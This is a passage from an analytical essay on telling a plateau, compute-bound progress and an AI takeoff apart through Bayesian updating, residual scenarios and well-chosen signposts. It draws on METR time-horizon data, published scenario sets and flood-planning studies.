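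Some of the disappointed readers were instead comparing GPT-5 with a very fast forecast. One commenter in the same discussion noted that the accelerating curve in *AI 2027* had the horizon at an 80 per cent success rate reaching four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 managed 25 minutes. The commenter doubted that any model would reach eight times GPT-5's figure that year. This was right, since Metavert gives GPT-5.2 only about 66 minutes in December. GPT-5 was useful evidence against that forecast, but it was not evidence for a plateau, because a model can miss an ambitious forecast without falling below the existing trend.

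| Sign available at the time | What it seemed to show | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models gain less than expected (late 2024) | A plateau | Progress continued through reasoning training |
| o1 and o3 improve quickly with a new method (late 2024) | At most a lull | Correct |
| Data-centre spending keeps growing (both years) | At most a lull | Correct, but spending would also grow early in a plateau |
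| GPT-5 falls short of *AI 2027* (August 2025) | Slower progress than the boldest forecasts | Correct |
| Horizons double every 135 days (August 2025) | Continued progress | Correct |
| Less than one doubling in seven months (November 2025) | A return to the older, slower trend | Wrong within weeks |

The signs that did best either concerned a cause or used many scores at once, while the worst relied on one method or a few recent models. But both episodes were false alarms, so they only test whether a sign wrongly indicates a plateau. Someone who dismissed every claim of a slowdown would have been right both times, but would also miss a real plateau. Modern AI provides no example of a plateau with which to test for that error.

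### What 2026 brought

Horizons rose faster in 2026 than many careful forecasters expected. In January, Cotra predicted that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80 per cent chance that it would be below 40. By early March she thought this much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

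On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published the next update, with results from a new set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about a working week and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon doubled 1.7 times between Opus 4.6 in February and Astra in September, or once every four months. The new suite relies mostly on estimates of how long the tasks take humans, so the horizon lengths it gives are less reliable than the growth rate. Still, a plateau that began in 2024 or 2025 is no longer plausible for this kind of work.

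The case is weaker for work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design AI evaluations that its researchers could use, and Faisal reports that none of the designs was good enough. The best model came close, though, whereas a year earlier all of them had been clearly below the standard. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from company data that horizons on real research tasks are far shorter than METR's trend implies and, at OpenAI, grew much more slowly between June and October. Faisal reports Naam's figures at an 80 per cent success rate as about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. A constant gap between tests and real work would not matter for detecting a stall, but a growing gap could mean either that progress on messy tasks had slowed while test scores kept rising or that staff gave the agents harder tasks as they improved. Giving successive models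 the same sample of real tasks would help distinguish these explanations.

Both trend measures have also shown faster progress. Bogaart and colleagues say that Fable 5.2 scored above even the faster trend the Epoch index has followed since reasoning models arrived, though it is only one data point. METR estimated that progress on Anthropic's own index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

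A single large jump can look like a lasting change of pace. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the data also fit quite well with a jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. METR's assessment rules out a jump with no change of slope, but it does not rule out this combination. If the combination is correct, an analyst who extends the 1.9-fold trend through 2027 will find progress about seven weeks behind that trend by the end of the year, and may report a slowdown even though the pace has not changed.

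## When the true future is not on the list

Every calculation so far has assumed that one of the listed scenarios is true, so Bayes' rule divides a total probability of 1 among them. If evidence makes one scenario less likely, the combined probability of the others must rise, even if the evidence was almost as unlikely under them.

Suppose an analyst lists two scenarios and thinks them equally likely. She then sees a reading that had a probability of 0.02 under the first scenario and 0.001 under the second. Her probability for the first rises to 95 per cent, although such a reading should occur only one time in fifty if that scenario is true.

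Now suppose she had also included a *residual scenario*, an entry for every future that nobody has described. Suppose she had given it a prior of 5 per cent and judged that the reading would have a probability of 0.3 if that scenario were true.

| | First scenario | Second scenario | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the reading | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.3 |
| Prior, closed list | 0.50 | 0.50 | none |
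| After the reading, closed list | 0.95 | 0.05 | none |
| Prior, with a residual | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.05 |
| After the reading, with a residual | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

(These numbers are invented.)

The likelihood ratio between the first two scenarios is 20 to 1 in both cases, so the closed list compares them correctly, but it wrongly leads the analyst to near-certainty. She could have noticed the problem even without a residual scenario, because the closed list gave the reading an overall probability of only about 1 per cent. Bayes' rule divides by that number, so she can easily overlook it afterwards. Analysis of competing hypotheses has the same weakness, since it ranks hypotheses only against one another.

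### Why more evidence doesn't help

When the true future is not on the list, an analyst who updates perfectly can become almost certain of a false scenario as evidence builds up, instead of learning that the list is wrong. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions When the Model Is Incorrect*, showed that when every model on the list is wrong, belief settles, under fairly general conditions, on the one closest to the truth. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average weight of evidence favoring the true model over the listed one.

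An event might happen in 30 per cent of quarters when one scenario puts the rate at 10 per cent and the other at 70 per cent. If it happens in six of 20 quarters, the evidence favours the 10 per cent scenario by 41 to 1, even though the chance of six or more events under that scenario is only about 1 per cent.

If two scenarios are equally close to the truth, the analyst may never settle on one. Suppose an event has a 50 per cent chance of happening each quarter, but the chance is 25 per cent under one scenario and 75 per cent under the other. Each quarter's result triples the odds in favour of one scenario or the other, so the analyst will be nearly certain of each at different times.

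The closest scenario is also closest only on the indicators she watches. A scenario that predicts test scores fairly well may be badly wrong about what limits research, and so about what will happen next.

### The catch-all hypothesis

Philosophers of science call the residual scenario the *catch-all hypothesis*. Abner Shimony argued in 1970 that scientists should always include one and give it a substantial prior. But it is hard to say how probable a piece of evidence would be if the catch-all were true. An astronomer in 1890 knew that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory of gravity. The catch-all then included general relativity, which explains the orbit, but nobody could have calculated what an unknown theory predicted. Wesley Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science, or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes* (1990), called the problem intractable because solving it would require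 predicting the future course of science.

The analyst's 60 per cent depends heavily on the probability she gave the reading under the residual, which she has no way of knowing. If she had chosen 0.03 instead of 0.3, the residual would have risen only to 13 per cent. With 0.003, the residual would have fallen to 1.5 per cent.

Salmon's solution was to compare specific theories with each other and leave the catch-all out. This is a sound way to report evidence, since the 20 to 1 ratio holds whatever the catch-all predicts. But it isn't enough for planning, because a government deciding how much to spend on preparing for a takeoff needs to know how likely a takeoff is, not just how likely it is relative to a plateau.

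### How little people notice omissions

People are poor at judging how much a list leaves out. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed participants a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked them to estimate the share of failures in each branch. One group saw six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. Another group saw the diagram with three of the named branches missing, so their estimates for "all other problems" should have been higher to cover the missing causes.

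| Missing branches | Share for "all other problems" | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | |
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 14% | 47% |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 23% | 61% |
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism (experienced mechanics) | 22% | 44% |

(The last column adds up the estimates that people gave for the same causes when they saw the full diagram.)

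Even the mechanics gave the missing causes much too little weight. Hirt and Castellan argued in 1988 that participants may have moved some of these causes into the remaining branches, for example by counting a flat battery as a fault in the starting system. That would make the neglect look worse than it was. Moving causes in this way would still be a problem with AI scenarios, because an analyst who stretches "progress continues" to cover an unexpected cause can no longer rely on the predictions she made for that scenario.

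Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a branch more total weight when it was split into two. Readers of scenario reports may make the same mistake. The Government Office for Science describes two futures in which AI progress slows, two in which it continues and one in which it takes off. Anyone who treated the five futures as equally likely would give a slowdown twice the probability of a takeoff, only because it occurs in two of them.

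### The scenario missing from the slowdown debate

AI progress came increasingly from reasoning training and from letting models reason for longer, a shift the Government Office for Science dates to the middle of 2024. Much of the debate over that year's slowdown reports was limited to two other possibilities, that scaling would continue, with larger models and more data bringing the usual gains, or that progress would stall.

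Evidence from the following year fits neither original possibility well. Hobbs and colleagues cite accounts that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI marketed as its largest model, improved less than its developers had hoped. It cost 15 times as much per word of output as GPT-4o, yet users of a popular ranking site preferred an updated GPT-4o. But GPT-5, which can reason at length, scored 99.6 per cent on a mathematics competition where GPT-4o had scored 42 per cent.

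The table uses invented probabilities to show how a third scenario would have changed the interpretation.

| | Scaling continues | Progress stalls | A new training method takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Probability that larger models disappoint | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Probability that mathematics scores jump anyway | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| After both readings | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.83 |

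An analyst with only the first two scenarios would have raised the probability of "progress stalls" to 86 per cent after the disappointing models, then cut it to 55 per cent after the jump in mathematics. She would have ended up almost where she started, even though both readings were very informative.

Adding the third scenario would have taken little foresight, since OpenAI's preview of o1 was already available. Although reasoning also improves with more computing power, the third scenario makes different predictions from the first. Hobbs and colleagues expect reasoning training to help most on tasks such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and note that its gains seem to carry over to other tasks less well than gains from larger models. They also report that OpenAI increased reasoning training tenfold between o1 and o3, which came out four months apart. Companies could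 not keep up that pace for long, so the third scenario also predicted a later slowdown that simple scaling did not.

### Four published sets

The main scenario sets in use include the OECD paper by Hobbs and colleagues and the report by the Government Office for Science. A third is appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026), a German outlook for European decision-makers that covers the next 36 months. The fourth, *The future of AI* by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), has five scenarios with two endings each.

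| Set | What it varies | What it leaves out | What it gives readers to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and colleagues | Speed of progress: stalls, slows, continues or accelerates | Changes of speed before 2030 | Lengths of tasks that AI could complete in 2030 |
| Government Office for Science | Six uncertainties, including capability, adoption and security | A plateau, and any response by the UK government | Nothing specific |
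| appliedAI Institute | Speed only: plateau (5%), continued pace (50%) or accelerated pace (45%) | Differences in cause between futures with the same speed | Signals, thresholds and eight triggers |
| CFG | Speed, and how few organisations control advanced AI | Fast progress without automated research | Yearly estimates of two measures |

Hobbs and colleagues say their four classes are not exhaustive. For example, AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau. They also describe eight variants in which some abilities lead or lag the rest, such as AI that is very capable but forgetful. They publish no list of signposts, but their task lengths for 2030 could serve as a starting point. For software, these are 4 hours if progress stalls, 2 days if it slows, 24 days if it continues and over a month if it accelerates.

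These figures are already out of date. The calculation started from GPT-5's time horizon of 137 minutes. It assumed that horizons would double every seven months if progress continued, and that each doubling would take 10 per cent less time than the last if progress accelerated. On both paths, horizons should have been between 8 and 9 hours thirteen months later. METR estimates GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about 40 hours, which is roughly three standard errors above even the accelerated path if the standard error is again 0.75 doublings.

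An analyst using only these paths would update slightly towards acceleration over continued progress, by about 1.5 to 1. But the reading was more than 30 times as likely on a steady path that doubled every four months as on the accelerating one. The horizons come from different sets of tasks, so the exact ratio is doubtful. The main problem was probably that the OECD's paths started with too slow a trend, not that progress accelerated as its fastest scenario describes.

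The Government Office for Science asks policymakers to work out what to monitor. Its method for choosing scenarios can exclude many possible futures before publication. For the original 2023 scenarios, the office combined two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations. It removed those that seemed implausible or incoherent, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 version mostly assumes that more capable AI leads to wider adoption, although the office acknowledges that high capability and low adoption could occur together.

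Users can shorten the list further. When Britain's health department adapted the 2026 set, it assumed that AI would be highly capable, so it dropped both slowdown scenarios and kept the other three. This is reasonable for testing whether hospitals could cope with advanced AI. But anyone who used only those three to interpret new evidence could not conclude that progress was slowing.

appliedAI Institute calls its three projections "mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive", and explains that one of them "will most closely describe what actually happens". A closest match exists for any list, however bad, so this doesn't show that the list is complete. Sorting futures by speed alone does cover every possible speed. But two futures with the same speed can have different causes, and then the same reading may have very different probabilities in each.

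The institute publishes more signposts than the other three organisations, but many of them distinguish poorly between scenarios. Of its eight triggers for changing the probabilities, five point to acceleration, two to a plateau and one to different projections depending on the context. None points to continued pace, the projection it considers most likely. One acceleration trigger is met if several companies report that AI writes most of their research code, which would happen in all three futures. Another is met if 50,000 humanoid robots are in commercial use, although elsewhere the institute expects at least that many a year under continued pace.

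The institute's signpost for a plateau was that scores on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles, would stagnate below 50 per cent. The same page reports a score of 84.6 per cent, so this can no longer happen even if progress stops tomorrow. The institute justifies the 5 per cent probability it gives a plateau partly by saying that no serious researcher predicts stagnation, but some of the experts Hobbs and colleagues consulted thought it plausible. The probability may still be about right, but an analyst would need a new signpost to know when to raise it.

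CFG built its scenario set from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make research at least three times faster. The answers give 512 combinations, and the team removed those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It left out futures in which powerful AI models are freely available without large-scale misuse. It did so to keep the set small and because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because such futures are unlikely. That is a sensible choice for planning, but it makes the set unsafe to use for Bayesian updating.

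For each year, CFG estimates two measures, the compute used in the largest training run and the score on RE-Bench, a METR test of AI research skills on which a score of 1 matches a strong human solution. Scores rise by roughly 0.05 to 0.1 a year in the gradual scenarios and 0.2 to 0.25 in the faster ones, so the two groups should separate within a few years. Training compute initially grows 2.5-fold a year in the plateau and 3.5-fold in the takeoff, and growth then slows more sharply in the plateau. Multiplying each year's growth by CFG's stated rate of slowing gives largest runs that differ by a factor of only 1.4 after one year but almost 6 after three. CFG warns that the comparison between scenarios is more useful than any single estimate.

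### Checking whether the whole list has failed

The easiest remedy is to record how probable each reading was under the best-fitting scenario on the list, as well as how the scenarios compare. The statistician George Box recommended checks of this kind in 1980. In the example with 20 quarters, the check would have shown that the chance of so many events was only 1 per cent under the leading scenario. It would also have flagged the time horizon of GPT-6 Astra as a poor fit for all four OECD paths.

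Analysts who watch many indicators will get false alarms. An analyst who follows 30 independent indicators, each with a 2 per cent chance of an extreme reading even when the best scenario is true, has a 45 per cent chance of seeing at least one such reading. She should therefore look for several surprises in the same direction, or for one that persists when researchers repeat the measurement. For a numerical indicator, she should use the probability of a reading at least as extreme as the one she saw, since any exact value is improbable.

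These checks catch surprises only in things that someone measures. An analyst who tracked only the overall pace of progress in 2025 would have seen nothing unusual, because reasoning training kept the pace up while the gains from larger models shrank.

### Varying causes as well as speed

Scenarios that differ in cause make more specific predictions, so they are easier to prove wrong. In the British set, for example, progress slows at about the same time in "Open Frontier" and "Slow Burn", but in "Open Frontier" it slows because geopolitical conflict disrupts chip supplies. Although AI systems end up with similar abilities in both, chip deliveries should fall sharply only in "Open Frontier".

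The drawback of dividing futures by cause is that nobody can list every cause. For example, a list of takeoff, compute-bound progress and a plateau omits some possibilities. AI might do most research while human judgment remains the slow part. A new training method might speed up progress once without starting a feedback loop. Governments might halt the largest training runs just as a takeoff was beginning. An analyst can combine the two approaches by dividing futures by speed, which covers everything, and then listing the main causes of each speed, including an entry for "some other cause".

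### Can a residual scenario explain anything?

A residual scenario can seem like cheating. Because it has no content, its supporters could claim after any surprise that it had made the surprise likely, and no evidence could count against it.

This objection is right about a residual whose predictions people fill in afterwards. But an analyst can fix them in advance, and because the probabilities of all possible readings must add up to 1, a residual that allows for every reading can't make any one of them very likely. In the example with 20 quarters, she could treat every possible rate for the event as equally likely under the residual, which gives each count from 0 to 20 the same probability, 1 in 21.

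| Events in 20 quarters | Probability if the rate is 10% | Probability under the residual | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.285 | 0.048 | The 10% scenario, 6 to 1 |
| 6 | 0.009 | 0.048 | The residual, 5 to 1 |

The residual's probability rises only when all the listed scenarios predict badly. If it started at 5 per cent, six events would raise it to 36 per cent, which is a clear warning even though the 10 per cent scenario would still lead with 63 per cent.

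This only partly solves Salmon's problem. Nobody knows that every rate is equally likely in an undescribed future, and a different spread would give different numbers. An analyst should try two or three spreads and treat the residual's probability as a rough warning that the list may be missing the true future. The analyst also can't tell from a high value what to prepare for, so a high value should prompt a search for a specific new scenario.

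### Revising the list

Scenario sets about AI go out of date quickly. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* dates from 2023, but the office published it only in April 2025, after the shift to reasoning models. CFG added an ending with more widely spread AI development to its takeoff scenario during the project, after DeepSeek and other Chinese companies released competitive models. appliedAI Institute prints the date of its last expert review, so readers can at least see which events its authors could have known about.

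Each version of the scenario list should be dated and stay available, so that people can check old predictions against what happened. It would also help to revise the list on a regular schedule, such as every six months. Analysts who revise it only when their favourite scenario is doing badly will tend to make changes that favour that scenario.

A new scenario needs a prior, which naturally comes from the residual. The analyst should ask how probable she would have thought the scenario before she saw the evidence that suggested it, then apply that evidence once. In the reasoning example, two readings raised the probability of the new training method from a prior of 10 per cent to 83 per cent. If she added the scenario at 83 per cent because of those readings and then updated on them again, she would wrongly put it above 99 per cent.

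## Building a set in which every scenario has its own signposts

An analyst who has settled on a list of scenarios still has to choose what to watch. She needs a small set of signposts that separates every pair of scenarios, and she can build one in seven steps:

1. Write each scenario as a causal account of what drives progress and what limits it.
2. List what should happen if the account is true, and what should almost never happen.
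3. Turn these into candidate readings, and give each one a probability under every scenario.
4. Drop candidates that don't separate any pair.
5. For each pair, add up how well the remaining candidates separate it.
6. Keep at least two signposts per pair that don't rest on the same data.
7. Write down the threshold, the date and the intended change of belief before any reading arrives.

### From causal accounts to candidates

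The three running scenarios already have causal accounts, so the analyst can next list the events each one makes unlikely. These events tend to be more useful than the ones a scenario predicts, which its rivals often predict too. In a takeoff, software progress should not hold steady for years after AI has taken over most of the research. Under compute-bound progress, software should not keep accelerating while research compute grows at its usual pace. In a plateau, new models should not keep beating old ones on unfamiliar tasks.

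Suppose an analyst in December 2026 considers nine candidate indicators, each with a reading due at the end of 2027. The table gives her probabilities, which are invented, under a takeoff (T), compute-bound progress (C) and a plateau (P). The last three columns show, in decibans, how well each candidate separates each pair of scenarios.

| Candidate | T | C | P | T and C | T and P | C and P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
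| 1. AI writes over 95 per cent of code at three leading companies | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 2. AI does over half of a leading company's research with only high-level supervision | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 3. Time horizons double at least twice | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 9.5 | 8.1 |
| 4. The largest training run uses at least three times as much compute as any in 2026 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
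| 5. A leading company delays a model for lack of chips | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 6. New models solve no more of a secret set of hard tasks than year-old models do | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.0 | 8.9 | 8.1 |
| 7. The extra price that customers pay for the newest models falls by half | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 8. Software efficiency improves at least twice as fast as in 2026, while research compute grows no faster | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 0.3 |
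| 9. Experiments' share of research spending rises by ten percentage points | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

If a candidate has probability p under one scenario and q under another, then

separation = ½ × (p − q) × (w(p) − w(q)), where w(p) = 10 × log₁₀(p ÷ (1 − p))

This is the average weight of evidence in favour of the true scenario, if the two are equally likely. It counts evidence both from seeing the event and from not seeing it. For candidate 8, takeoff and compute-bound progress differ by 0.37 in probability and 9.7 in w, which gives 1.8 decibans.

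### Checking every pair

Candidate 1 provides less than one deciban of evidence between any two scenarios, so the analyst drops it. Candidates 2 to 7 mainly show whether AI is still improving, although two seem to be signs of a takeoff, two of compute limits and two of a plateau. Together they provide more than 24 decibans for each pair that includes the plateau, but only 0.7 for separating a takeoff from compute-bound progress, a likelihood ratio of less than 1.2 to 1.

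Adding candidates 8 and 9 fills the gap. Candidate 8 requires test results and estimates of compute, while candidate 9 requires records of how companies spend their research budgets, so an error in one need not affect the other. The analyst can now use candidates 6 to 9 alone, because candidates 6 and 7 distinguish the plateau from both rival scenarios using test results and prices.

The repaired set is still weak for the hardest pair, a takeoff and compute-bound progress. If the two readings are independent given the scenario, seeing only candidate 8 would favour a takeoff by almost 10 to 1, and seeing only candidate 9 would favour compute-bound progress by almost 6 to 1. But the chance of seeing neither is 47 per cent in a takeoff and 46 per cent under compute-bound progress. If she saw neither, she would learn almost nothing about this pair and would need to wait for later readings.

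Flood planners have met the same problem. Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans (2019), in *Assessing the Capacity of Adaptive Policy Pathways to Adapt on Time*, tested signposts for the Afsluitdijk, a 32-kilometre Dutch dam that either faster sea-level rise or stronger storm surges could make unsafe. The average rate of sea-level rise over ten years detected a dangerous acceleration with very few errors, but it could hardly distinguish stronger storm surges from no change. The yearly maximum water level, averaged over 20 years, detected both dangers.

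That signpost failed at the separate task of showing that the risk had fallen far enough for engineers to remove part of the dam's outer core. Adding data from four neighbouring measuring stations reduced the errors, but the calculation ignored any correlation between the stations. One storm can raise the water at all five, so the real improvement was probably smaller.

*How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies* (Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2019) proposes four criteria for choosing signposts. *Relevance* is how closely a quantity tracks what planners care about, and *observability* is how well the data reveal that quantity. *Completeness* means the set covers every important uncertainty, and *parsimony* means it contains no more signposts than necessary. Overlapping signposts reduce parsimony and can create a false sense of confirmation.

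They allow two exceptions that also make sense for AI. Planners needn't separate two causes that call for the same action, so someone who would act the same way in a takeoff and under compute-bound progress wouldn't need to tell them apart. An extra signpost can also be worth keeping if it might reveal a future that nobody listed, as Candidate 3 could. If time horizons kept doubling while new models did no better on the secret tasks, the analyst should suspect a fault in one of the measurements or a missing scenario.

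### Early warning and late confirmation

Raso and colleagues also tested two signposts on the Niger River at Niamey, the capital of Niger. They imagined a policy from 1985 to raise the city's levees if dangerous floods became more frequent than once in 25 years. The first signpost, the average yearly peak flow over 15 years, began to rise in 1997 and passed its highest trigger value in 2012. The second, the largest peak in 25 years, stayed below its lowest trigger until 2010, then clearly passed it in 2012. The average gave earlier warning, but it barely responds to changes in how much floods vary from year to year. The maximum tracked the danger more directly but was noisier, and even together the two signposts did not give a clear signal.

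Haasnoot et al (2015) tested signposts on simulated futures of the Rhine. They created 20 records of the river's flow, each 100 years long, for each of three futures: no climate change, moderate change and strong change. A signpost gave a signal when its value fell outside the range of the 20 records with no climate change.

| Signpost | Half the strong-change records give a signal by | All do by |
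|---|---|---|
| Average flow from July to October | 2024 | 2036 |
| Days of very low flow | 2029 | 2050 |
| Days of very high flow | 2043 | Not by 2100 |
| One-in-ten-year peak flow | 2050 | Not by 2100 |
| One-in-ten-year low flow | 2078 | 2096 |

Average summer flow was a much better indicator than the extremes, although people worry most about extremes. With moderate change, only days of very high flow gave a signal in half the records, and not until 2088. The set therefore barely distinguished moderate change from no change. Some signals came as early as 2003, two years into the simulation, and were probably false alarms. A 21st record with no climate change would fall outside the range of the other 20 about one time in ten.

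Water professionals who watched such records unfold often mistook floods for a trend. In one session with strong climate change, 50 years passed without severe flooding, and a participant concluded that nothing was happening. People who follow AI may make the same mistakes with impressive or disappointing model releases.

Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, add that a signpost should be measurable, timely, reliable, convincing and connected to the institutions that have to act. Signposts near the cause, such as rainfall, tend to change early, while those near the impact, such as flood damage, change later but persuade more people. They suggest calling a trend a strong signal if its significance level is below 5 per cent and a weak one if it is between 5 and 25 per cent. A weak signal can justify research and preparation, but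 large investments usually need a strong one.

The table applies this to two versions of candidate 8, again with invented probabilities.

| | Early signpost | Late signpost |
|---|---|---|
| Date | June 2027 | December 2028 |
| Pace of software progress, compared with 2026 | At least 1.5 times | At least 4 times |
| Probability in a takeoff | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Probability under compute-bound progress | 0.25 | 0.03 |
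| Likelihood ratio for a takeoff, if seen | 2 | 20 |
| Separation, in decibans | 0.6 | 4.8 |

An analyst who thought the two scenarios equally likely would raise the probability of a takeoff to 67 per cent after seeing the early signpost, or 95 per cent after seeing the late one alone. But if a government needs 18 months to set up inspections of AI companies, and a takeoff would be beyond its control by the end of 2029, the late signpost would come too late. The early one would leave enough time, but would give a false alarm in a quarter of compute-bound futures.

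The government could use both signposts, the early one to trigger cheap preparations and the late one to trigger expensive measures. The best thresholds depend on what each kind of mistake costs. For the Dutch dam, Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans found that the trigger value with the lowest expected cost ranged from 2.3 to 2.6 metres, depending on which danger was growing.

### Writing the rule down

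A rule set in advance can still leave too much open, as Anthropic's policy threshold for AI-driven acceleration does. The threshold is a pace twice the best earlier one. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4-fold when other companies' models are included. Two analysts could therefore use the same scores and disagree about whether Anthropic has passed the threshold. The rule, as Cotra quotes it, also covers progress the company *expects* as well as progress it observes, which adds uncertainty. A rule should also name the data, the method of analysis and the person who will judge the result.

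It should state the intended change of belief too. If the analyst starts with probabilities of 0.45 for a takeoff, 0.40 for compute-bound progress and 0.15 for a plateau, her record could look like this:

| Signpost | Scenario it points to | Probability now | If seen by the end of 2027 | If not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8. Software efficiency | Takeoff | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.32 |
| 9. Experiments' share of spending | Compute-bound | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
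| 6. Secret tasks | Plateau | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| 7. Price of the newest models | Plateau | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.07 |

(Each row assumes that she has not yet seen the other readings.)

The AI Futures Project had part of such a record when METR published its findings. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from those findings that AI was making progress 1.7 times faster. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the probability of a speed-up at least that large by November below 4 per cent, so anyone can see how much the findings should have surprised them. All of them now expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, whereas their most bullish member had previously given it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

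The team seems not to have decided in advance how much such a finding should change its forecast, so it worked this out afterwards in several ways. One method kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, which gave a median date of February 2027. Keeping only those that also matched a 1.2-fold speed-up in May gave a later date. The team reached no firm conclusion about why its model had been wrong.

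Without a written rule, people can easily reinterpret a signpost that disappoints them. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes opinion swinging towards rapid progress in early 2025 and away from it later that year, while AI kept getting steadily more useful. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that many people revised their forecasts after METR's report, but many sceptics remained. The sceptics may have good reasons, but unless they said beforehand what METR would need to find to change their minds, nobody can tell whether they had already allowed for such a result or are explaining it away.

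Companies can also withhold a reading. Anthropic described its redactions from METR's report as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That motive would probably be stronger in a takeoff, because the secrets would be more valuable. An analyst should therefore treat silence as another possible reading, with its own probability under each scenario. If companies would withhold the figures for candidate 9 with a probability of 0.7 in a takeoff, 0.5 under compute-bound progress and 0.4 in a plateau, silence would raise her probability of a takeoff from 0.45 to 0.55.

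It helps analysts to know when evidence has been withheld. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. A company that publishes only its most flattering measures is harder to guard against. Analysts should name the measures they want in advance and give less weight to any that a company introduces alongside good results.

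### An audit of Newman's indicators

Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, published a set of indicators in January 2025 in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* The essay defines AGI as AI that can replace people cost-effectively in more than 95 per cent of economic activity. Newman began well by writing causal accounts of a slow and a fast scenario and looking for differences between them. AI has no earth-shaking impact by 2035 in the slow scenario, while AGI could arrive within about four years in the fast one. Newman expected major progress on many indicators in 2025, and on more or less all of them in 2026, if the world was on the fast path.

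| Indicator | Did it separate slow from fast? | Reading by late 2026 | Clear enough to count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning improves and spreads beyond mathematics, science and code | Only the spread did | Near-perfect mathematics scores, mixed results elsewhere | Only for mathematics and code |
| AI handles work that depends on messy context | Yes | Better, but still unreliable | No |
| AI makes fewer silly mistakes and is harder to trick | Yes | No agreed measure | No |
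| People widely adopt AI agents | Yes | Yes in software, less clear elsewhere | For software |
| People use AI for longer and longer tasks | Yes | Yes in software and AI research | For those fields |
| AI spreads beyond early adopters | Weakly | Growing use, but no threshold | No |
| A larger model brings a broad leap, preferably by the end of 2025 | Yes | Missed in 2025 | Yes, for slow |
| Spending on data centres grows geometrically | Weakly | Yes | Yes, for fast |
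| At least one major breakthrough a year | Yes | Disputed | No |

High mathematics scores are weak evidence for the fast scenario because Newman's slow scenario also predicted ever more impressive results on FrontierMath. The scenarios differed over whether AI would improve at long tasks and at messy work, which has no clear right answers. METR's latest time horizon of about a working week is strong evidence against the slow scenario's prediction that tasks longer than a few hours would be especially difficult. The evidence about messy work is much less clear. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) discusses experiments that include a real café and a shop with AI managers, and considers the gap between tidy and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

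The agent indicators gave the best readings. In the slow scenario, agents would get mostly poor results in 2025, and people would still be announcing "the Year of the Agent" well after 2030. Wiblin recounts that the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025, then two months later called them "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession". *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that coding agents had become far more useful and popular by April 2026. The evidence was clear for software, but Newman had asked for adoption across a wide range of workplaces and consumer uses.

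Newman weakened the indicator about early adopters by adding that regulation or entrenched interests might delay adoption even on a fast path. The caveat is reasonable, but it makes slow adoption weak evidence against a fast path. Growth in data-centre spending was easy to see, but it would do little to rule out the slow scenario, which allowed for a temporary pullback without requiring one.

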